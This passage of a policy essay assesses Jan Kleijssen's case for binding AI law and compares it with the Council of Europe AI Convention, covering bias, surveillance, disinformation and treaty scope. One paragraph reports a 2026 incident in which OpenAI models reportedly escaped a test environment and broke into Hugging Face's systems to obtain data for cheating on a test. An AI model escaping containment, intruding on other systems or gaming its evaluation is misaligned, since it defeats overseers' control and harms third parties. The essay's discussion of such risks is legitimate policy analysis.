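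He also said that algorithms in the United States often concluded that African American suspects should not get bail. The best-known evidence is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were right, and statisticians have since proved that a score generally cannot be fair in both senses when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Binding law would therefore have to specify which kind of fairness it requires, and Kleijssen's explanation, "biased data", does not settle that choice.

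The Tech For Good interview includes the case of England's 2020 exam grades, told in the magazine's words rather than Kleijssen's. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator used a formula based partly on each school's past results, which lowered around 40% of the grades teachers had predicted. Public protest led the government to withdraw the results within days, faster than any court could have acted. The formula used ordinary statistics rather than machine learning, so the case is evidence against careless automation in general.

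### Surveillance in an emergency

Kleijssen wrote most fully about surveillance in June 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. At least 40 countries had by then introduced contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near someone infected. In *Technologies numériques, intelligence artificielle et lutte contre la COVID-19*, Kleijssen (2020) accepted that such apps could be useful if they were voluntary, respected privacy and formed part of a wider health policy. He worried that employers could press staff to install an app, that older and poorer people without smartphones would miss out, and that people might hide an infection for fear of stigma. He mentioned a South Korean patient who had visited nightclubs popular with gay people.

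His larger fear was that a new pandemic, a terrorist attack or any other crisis might well make intrusive tools seem legitimate. He wrote that lawmakers should assess the tools' real benefits and then set clear limits. He cited as a precedent the street cameras that, by his account, Britain installed in the 1970s after attacks by the Irish Republican Army. He said the attacks of 11 September 2001 helped to spread such cameras around the world. He claimed that the public came to trust them mainly because of strong legal guarantees, not because of experts' assurances or "vague ethical frameworks".

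The history fits his warning better than it fits this last claim. Britain's street cameras multiplied in the 1990s, but parliament did not pass a law specifically on public surveillance cameras until 2012. People had evidently got used to the cameras long before then, which suggests that the public may accept surveillance without legal guarantees.

Norway is his better example. Its app, Smittestopp, stored users' locations centrally. The data protection authority asked for its suspension, and the health authorities withdrew it in June 2020, two months after launch. The Norwegian regulator acted at once, using the same kind of data protection law that the Dutch authorities had neglected for years. It is less certain that binding law can restrain a state in a security emergency, and the AI Convention itself exempts national security activities.

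### Disinformation, deepfakes and the power of a few firms

The harms to democracy are the least documented part of his case. In the Leiden lecture, Kleijssen said that AI-powered tools had spread false claims about vaccines during the pandemic and so contributed to deaths. He added that fake news travels much faster than the truth, especially with AI's help. A large study of Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) supports the claim about speed but not the claim about AI. It found that automated accounts spread true and false stories about equally, and that people caused the difference in speed. In a 2020 article, Kleijssen had noted that AI was also helping to fight false information about the virus.

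He said that early deepfakes of politicians had been mostly funny, but that newer ones were disconcertingly realistic. He gave no example of one that had changed an election. In 2021, his example of political manipulation was the "Facebook-Oxford Analytica scandal", by which he meant Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that took data from millions of Facebook users for political advertising. That was a serious breach of privacy, but its effect on voters remains unproven.

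Drawing on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he also warned that people might gradually lose control of their own culture if machines came to write a society's laws, news and literature. He found this more realistic than a sudden catastrophe. It is still a prediction, although he criticised others for dwelling on future risks.

Kleijssen told the Leiden audience that never had so few people held so much power over so many. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, later made a similar complaint. In September 2026 he said that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Human rights law can make states protect people from what AI companies do, but it is poorly suited to reducing the companies' size or influence, and Kleijssen proposed no specific measure to reduce either.

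### The open letters of 2023

The open letters that Kleijssen called disingenuous warned of much greater dangers. The first, in March 2023, called for the six-month pause, and a one-sentence statement in May ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He was convinced that the letters were meant to feed hype around the leading companies' products, and he found it revealing that they did not mention climate change. He thought present harms were more urgent, including the death of a young Belgian who had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to.

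Kleijssen conflated the two texts and named Elon Musk and Sam Altman as signatories. Musk signed only the first and Altman only the second, so Altman had not asked for the pause that Kleijssen thought would protect leading companies like his. Kleijssen's suspicion fits Musk better, since Musk was founding his own AI company at the time.

Many other signatories had no product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a leading academic researcher, signed both texts, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely about the risks, signed the second. The March letter also raised propaganda and job losses, and it called for much the same measures as Kleijssen wanted, including regulators, audits and liability for harm.

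Whatever anyone's motives, the signatories can also argue that governments have to act on the risk of catastrophe before there are victims, because a court can order the state to repay a family but cannot undo a catastrophe. The Irish Times (2026) quotes Beth Barnes, who leads METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as saying, "I am an expert telling you, you should freak out". The Ethics Centre argues that climate change already has a global treaty and a scientific panel, while the loss of human control over AI has almost nothing comparable. On that view, leaving climate change off the list was not a sign of bad faith.

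Kleijssen's position still has defenders, including Domino and Weedon (2026), who complain in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that imagined catastrophes dominate the debate and draw attention away from what AI is doing to people's rights now. They discuss a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on the test. Headlines described a "rogue" agent, but Domino and Weedon stress the human decisions behind the incident. In May, an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet.

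They are right that people made those decisions, and law can hold people responsible for them. But the incident weakens the contrast between present and future harm. Kleijssen had asked whether anyone should lose sleep over powerful models and answered no, "at least not yet". Three years later, models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, so some loss of control was a present harm, though a small one compared with the Dutch scandal.

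Human rights officials no longer treat the two concerns as competing. In 2025, Türk warned that generative AI threatened privacy and political participation. In September 2026, he said that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). He asked states to agree on red lines.

Later that month, leaders and ministers of 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. They also want governments to consider a new international body that would set standards and check compliance, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The call is not binding, so Kleijssen's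 objection to voluntary codes also applies to it.

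## The treaty he wanted and the treaty that was signed

Kleijssen often defended the idea of an AI treaty by citing the Council of Europe's earlier binding rules on data protection (Convention 108, 1981), biomedicine (the Oviedo Convention, 1997) and cybercrime (the Budapest Convention, 2001). These treaties show that states will accept law on a new technology, but they are weaker evidence that states would accept the particular law he wanted for AI.

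### Three earlier treaties

In *Keynote 02 2022*, Kleijssen (2022) told EuroDIG, a yearly European conference on internet governance, that most countries had no data protection law when Convention 108 appeared. He said that it had since gained more than 55 parties and influenced many national laws. So states can agree on rules before most of them have any of their own. But the treaty spread slowly. Uruguay, the first party outside Europe, joined in 2013, 32 years after the convention opened for signature, and the United States has never joined. Membership is also a poor guide to compliance. Russia became a party in 2013 too, and Moscow later built one of Europe's largest networks of facial recognition cameras.

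The Oviedo Convention is the best precedent for red lines. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and by January 1998 states were signing a protocol that banned the cloning of human beings. But nobody was cloning people, and no industry or ministry depended on it. An AI red line such as a ban on predicting who will reoffend would, by contrast, take away a tool that courts already use. The convention has also stayed European. Even within Europe, Germany considered it too permissive and the United Kingdom too restrictive, and neither signed.

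The Budapest Convention, with seventy parties including the United States, is Kleijssen's strongest example of reach. He said in 2023 that the Council of Europe was also running training in some 130 countries. The comparison with an AI treaty is probably weakest on what governments gain by joining. Parties to the Budapest Convention help one another obtain electronic evidence, so French police benefit when Brazil joins, but they would gain nothing comparable from a Brazilian promise to check its own benefits software for bias. The convention also gives governments more power to investigate, whereas an AI treaty based on human rights would mostly limit what they can do.

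In his 2023 Leiden lecture, Kleijssen called the Budapest Convention "the only convention on cybercrime". That was too strong, since Arab states had adopted one in 2010 and an African Union convention that covers cybercrime had entered into force three weeks before the lecture. In 2022 he had more accurately called it the only such treaty at the global level, but that is no longer true. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, though it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

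The UN cybercrime treaty also weakens his argument about speed. He told EuroDIG that treaty negotiations at the United Nations take up to ten years, if not longer. The General Assembly adopted the cybercrime treaty five years after deciding to draft it. The Council of Europe also took five years, from its ministers' first instructions on AI in May 2019 to the adoption of the AI Convention in May 2024. Kleijssen could still reply that human rights groups criticised the UN text for weak safeguards against surveillance, and that a smaller group of mostly democratic states should be able to write a better treaty.

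### What he asked for and what states agreed

By 2023 Kleijssen wanted a treaty with general principles covering AI systems from design to use. It would require states to assess risks and set up supervisory bodies, and countries outside Europe could join. At EuroDIG he had also said that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and that anyone subject to a machine's decision should be able to appeal to a human.

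The final text, in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has 36 articles. It includes nearly all the subjects he wanted it to cover but often lets each state decide how much to do.

| Subject | What Kleijssen wanted | What the AI Convention provides |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | Safeguards from the design stage onwards | States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Most research on unreleased systems falls outside it (Article 3) |
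| Private companies | The same minimum safeguards | Each state chooses between applying the treaty's principles and duties and taking "other appropriate measures" (Article 3) |
| National security and defence | A strong treaty on national security | States need not apply the treaty to national security, and it does not cover defence (Article 3) |
| Risk assessment | Assessment of effects on human rights and the environment | States must have risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law assessed and reduced, with no such duty for the environment (Article 16) |
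| Red lines | Outright bans on some uses | Each state must "assess the need" for a ban (Article 16) |
| Remedies | Independent and effective remedies, with appeal to a human | Accessible and effective remedies, so far as a state's other obligations already require them, with no express right to human review (Articles 14 and 15) |
| Supervision | Oversight bodies | Independent national bodies, plus reports to a conference of the parties (Articles 23, 24 and 26) |

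The article on bans is the furthest from what Kleijssen asked for in 2019. A government can consider whether to forbid a use of AI, decide against a ban and still comply. Before the last round of talks, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, complained that the draft gave neither clear criteria for prohibiting uses nor any examples. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so states could add a ban later, as they did with cloning.

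The national security exemption weakens the treaty's protection against the emergency surveillance Kleijssen warned about in 2020, because a government that introduces intrusive tools after a terrorist attack would be the most likely to invoke the exemption. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who says the treaty's principles and duties are "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questions whether they can be enforced effectively.

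In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) accepted a good deal of compromise elsewhere but called this exemption "completely unjustified". The European Convention on Human Rights already lets states limit many rights for security if the limits are lawful, necessary and proportionate, and she wanted the same test here. States also don't have to report how they use the exemption.

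The exemption has two limits. According to the draft explanatory report, ordinary police work stays within the treaty unless national security is at stake. Security agencies must also still respect the human rights law that already binds them, so the exemption frees them only from the treaty's new duties. Defence was always likely to stay out, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it. That ruled out a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, one of the possible red lines Kleijssen had listed in 2019.

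Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that negotiators lowered the level of protection over the course of the negotiations. Yet she argues that the treaty's abstract approach to risk does not necessarily create weaker obligations than the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into categories. She has a point, because a list of high-risk uses can miss whatever its drafters failed to foresee. But someone has to decide what abstract duties require, and under this treaty that is mostly the state bound by them.

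### The dispute over private companies

Kleijssen compared a treaty limited to public authorities to a rule that requires state nuclear plants to meet safety standards but exempts private ones. The comparison supports his point well, because a biased system does the same damage whether a ministry or a bank runs it. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civil nuclear power plants regardless of who owns them.

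The comparison with nuclear plants is less helpful to him in other ways. Every nuclear plant is dangerous, while AI includes low-risk tools such as spam filters and spelling checkers. National and EU law would still have applied to companies under a narrower treaty. The nuclear convention also leaves out military plants and relies on reports that states review together, much like the AI Convention.

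The governments that wanted a narrower scope did not publicly explain their positions. The drafting sessions were confidential, and Stoyanova found nothing about individual states' positions in the public plenary documents. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) refers to media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to exclude the private sector. The United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe, so the pressure did not come only from non-members.

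In January 2024, campaigners wrote to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, assuming, plausibly, that his department feared a conflict with American law. Most rights in the US Constitution restrain the government and not companies, and Congress had passed no general law on AI or data privacy. Two thirds of the Senate would also have to approve the treaty. American negotiators therefore had good reason not to promise rules for companies, since Congress might never pass them. The campaigners argued that the United States could take an exception for itself without asking other countries "to sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish".

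Negotiators did consider a treaty that covered public and private bodies equally. It was one of three options in a December 2023 draft that Ævarsdóttir describes. Before the last meeting, they added versions in which the treaty would cover companies unless a state opted out. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because full coverage would have remained the default. The drafting group instead chose a system she calls "à la carte", in which each state must declare which of the two routes it will take and can amend its declaration at any time.

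A state that takes the weaker route still has to address the risks from private AI and report on what it has done. But two states could both comply while one passes detailed laws on recruitment software and the other relies largely on guidance. The Assembly (PACE) says it unanimously called the arrangement "a significant loophole".

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only three declarations in October 2026, and they already differ. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies in full. The EU will do so through the AI Act, and other EU law may also contribute. Ukraine, a Council of Europe member, has chosen "other appropriate measures", although Ævarsdóttir had expected every member that ratified to choose full application. The remaining signatories need not declare anything until they ratify.

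### What a person could do with the treaty

Suppose the woman who was refused housing benefit lives in a country where the treaty is in force. The state must give her an effective way to complain to a competent authority. It must also ensure that she has enough information about the system to contest a decision "made or substantially informed" by it. That wording covers more decisions than the EU's data protection rule, which applies to those based exclusively on automated processing.

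It is less clear that it would have helped the Dutch parents. The officials who decided their cases never saw the risk model's score, so a lawyer could argue that the model had not substantially informed the decisions. The treaty also provides for contesting the use of the system itself, which fits the Dutch case better, but only "where relevant and appropriate".

She also gets no clear right to have a person review her case. CAHAI had recommended one for the public sector, and the public drafts of January and December 2023 still mentioned human review. In the final version, only the explanatory report mentions it.

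She probably couldn't win in a national court by relying on the treaty alone. British courts enforce a treaty only if Parliament has written it into domestic law. Dutch courts can apply a treaty provision directly only if it is precise enough to bind everyone. Almost every article of the AI Convention requires "each Party" to "adopt or maintain measures", so a judge would probably conclude that the legislature has to act first. A court might still use the treaty to interpret an unclear national law.

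In the EU, she would have to rely on EU law. The European Commission (2025) proposed implementing the treaty only through the AI Act and other EU legislation. The AI Act already lets people complain to a supervisory authority and, for some high-risk systems, demand an explanation of a decision. The treaty therefore adds little for her, though it might make those rules harder for the EU to weaken later.

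She cannot bring a case under the AI Convention in Strasbourg, because the European Court of Human Rights rules only on the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols. Hans Franken, the Dutch law professor after whom the Leiden lecture is named, mistakenly said in his reply to Kleijssen that the treaty would be under "the ultimate control of the European Court of Human Rights". The mistake is natural, because the treaty and the Court both come from the Council of Europe.

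After trying the national courts, she can complain to the Court that the state discriminated against her or violated her privacy, and cite the AI Convention in support. Stoyanova notes that the Court regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), it held that it could draw even on treaties that the state concerned had not ratified. The AI Convention could therefore help people whose governments do not join it, as long as they live in a Council of Europe country. People in the United States, Canada or Japan cannot normally complain to the Court about their own governments.

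The Court has also begun to deal with AI without the new treaty. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found that Russia had violated the privacy and freedom of expression of a man whom the Moscow police had traced, apparently with facial recognition, after a peaceful protest in the metro. The ruling supports those who thought existing law could adapt, but it came almost four years after his arrest, and Russia had by then left the Council of Europe.

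### Reports instead of judges

Each state must report on how it has applied the treaty within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the member states' representatives. The Conference can identify problems and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text, but it cannot hear complaints from individuals or fine governments. States must settle disputes about the treaty through negotiation or other peaceful means. Any state can leave with little more than three months' notice.

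National oversight bodies may matter more. The treaty requires them to be independent and to have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A well-funded regulator with access to the Dutch risk model could have questioned its use of citizenship in 2013. Ævarsdóttir proposed spelling out the regulators' powers, including the power to investigate and to act on complaints, but the treaty included neither this proposal nor any of her other ten amendments.

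Kleijssen criticized the draft treaty on LinkedIn in the spring of 2024, after the negotiators had finished the text but before the ministers adopted it. Ævarsdóttir quotes him as writing that the draft "falls short of the high expectations" raised by CAHAI's final report. He said he had pushed hard for a strong treaty, especially on the private sector, national security and environmental impact assessments. The adopted text has the same gaps in all three areas, so his criticism applies to it too. He does not appear to have published a fuller assessment.

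He also agreed with critics of how the talks were run. In Leiden he had praised the presence of civil society and industry "at the table", but states did the detailed drafting in a group that observers could not attend, and the compromise on companies reached the full committee too late for a proper debate. Kleijssen had been one of the excluded observers, so he had a personal reason to complain. Ævarsdóttir, who took part for the Assembly, described the process similarly.

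Even so, he thought that the Conference of the Parties "can, and should" develop the treaty, as similar committees had done with the treaties on data protection and cybercrime. That is possible, but the Conference would need states that want stricter rules. Every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect, so one government could block a change that made coverage of companies compulsory. States that want stricter rules could instead write a separate protocol for themselves.

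### The case for a weaker treaty and who has joined it

The best defence of the compromise is that a strict treaty among a few European countries would have achieved less. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and people in other countries use their products. CAHAI had also thought that states would accept general duties more readily and that detailed ones might be premature. General treaties can lead to stricter ones. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few concrete duties, but two years later states added the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. Ævarsdóttir hoped that reporting and peer pressure would have a similar effect under the AI treaty, even on states that at first choose not to apply its duties to companies.

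Negotiators may have given up the part of the treaty that made American membership most valuable. If the United States joined and chose "other appropriate measures", it would have to apply the treaty to its public authorities but do much less about the companies whose products people use in other countries. The treaty also contains neither the bans in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act nor its detailed duties for companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was therefore exaggerating when, according to Eunews, she greeted the first signatures with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global".

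Hardly any signatories have ratified the compromise so far. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026: the EU, 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). The four Council members outside the EU that had not signed were Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed. Countries that took no part, such as India and Brazil, can join only after the treaty is in force and only if all existing parties agree.

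The EU is the only signatory known to have ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No individual state had ratified by late October.

The treaty is not in force in December 2026 and binds nobody yet, because it lacks the five ratifications it needs. At least three must come from Council of Europe member states, and the EU does not count as one. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, so this is not unusually slow. The Budapest and Oviedo conventions each took a little over two and a half years from opening for signature to entry into force, and Convention 108 took more than four. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified the AI Convention before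 the end of December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.
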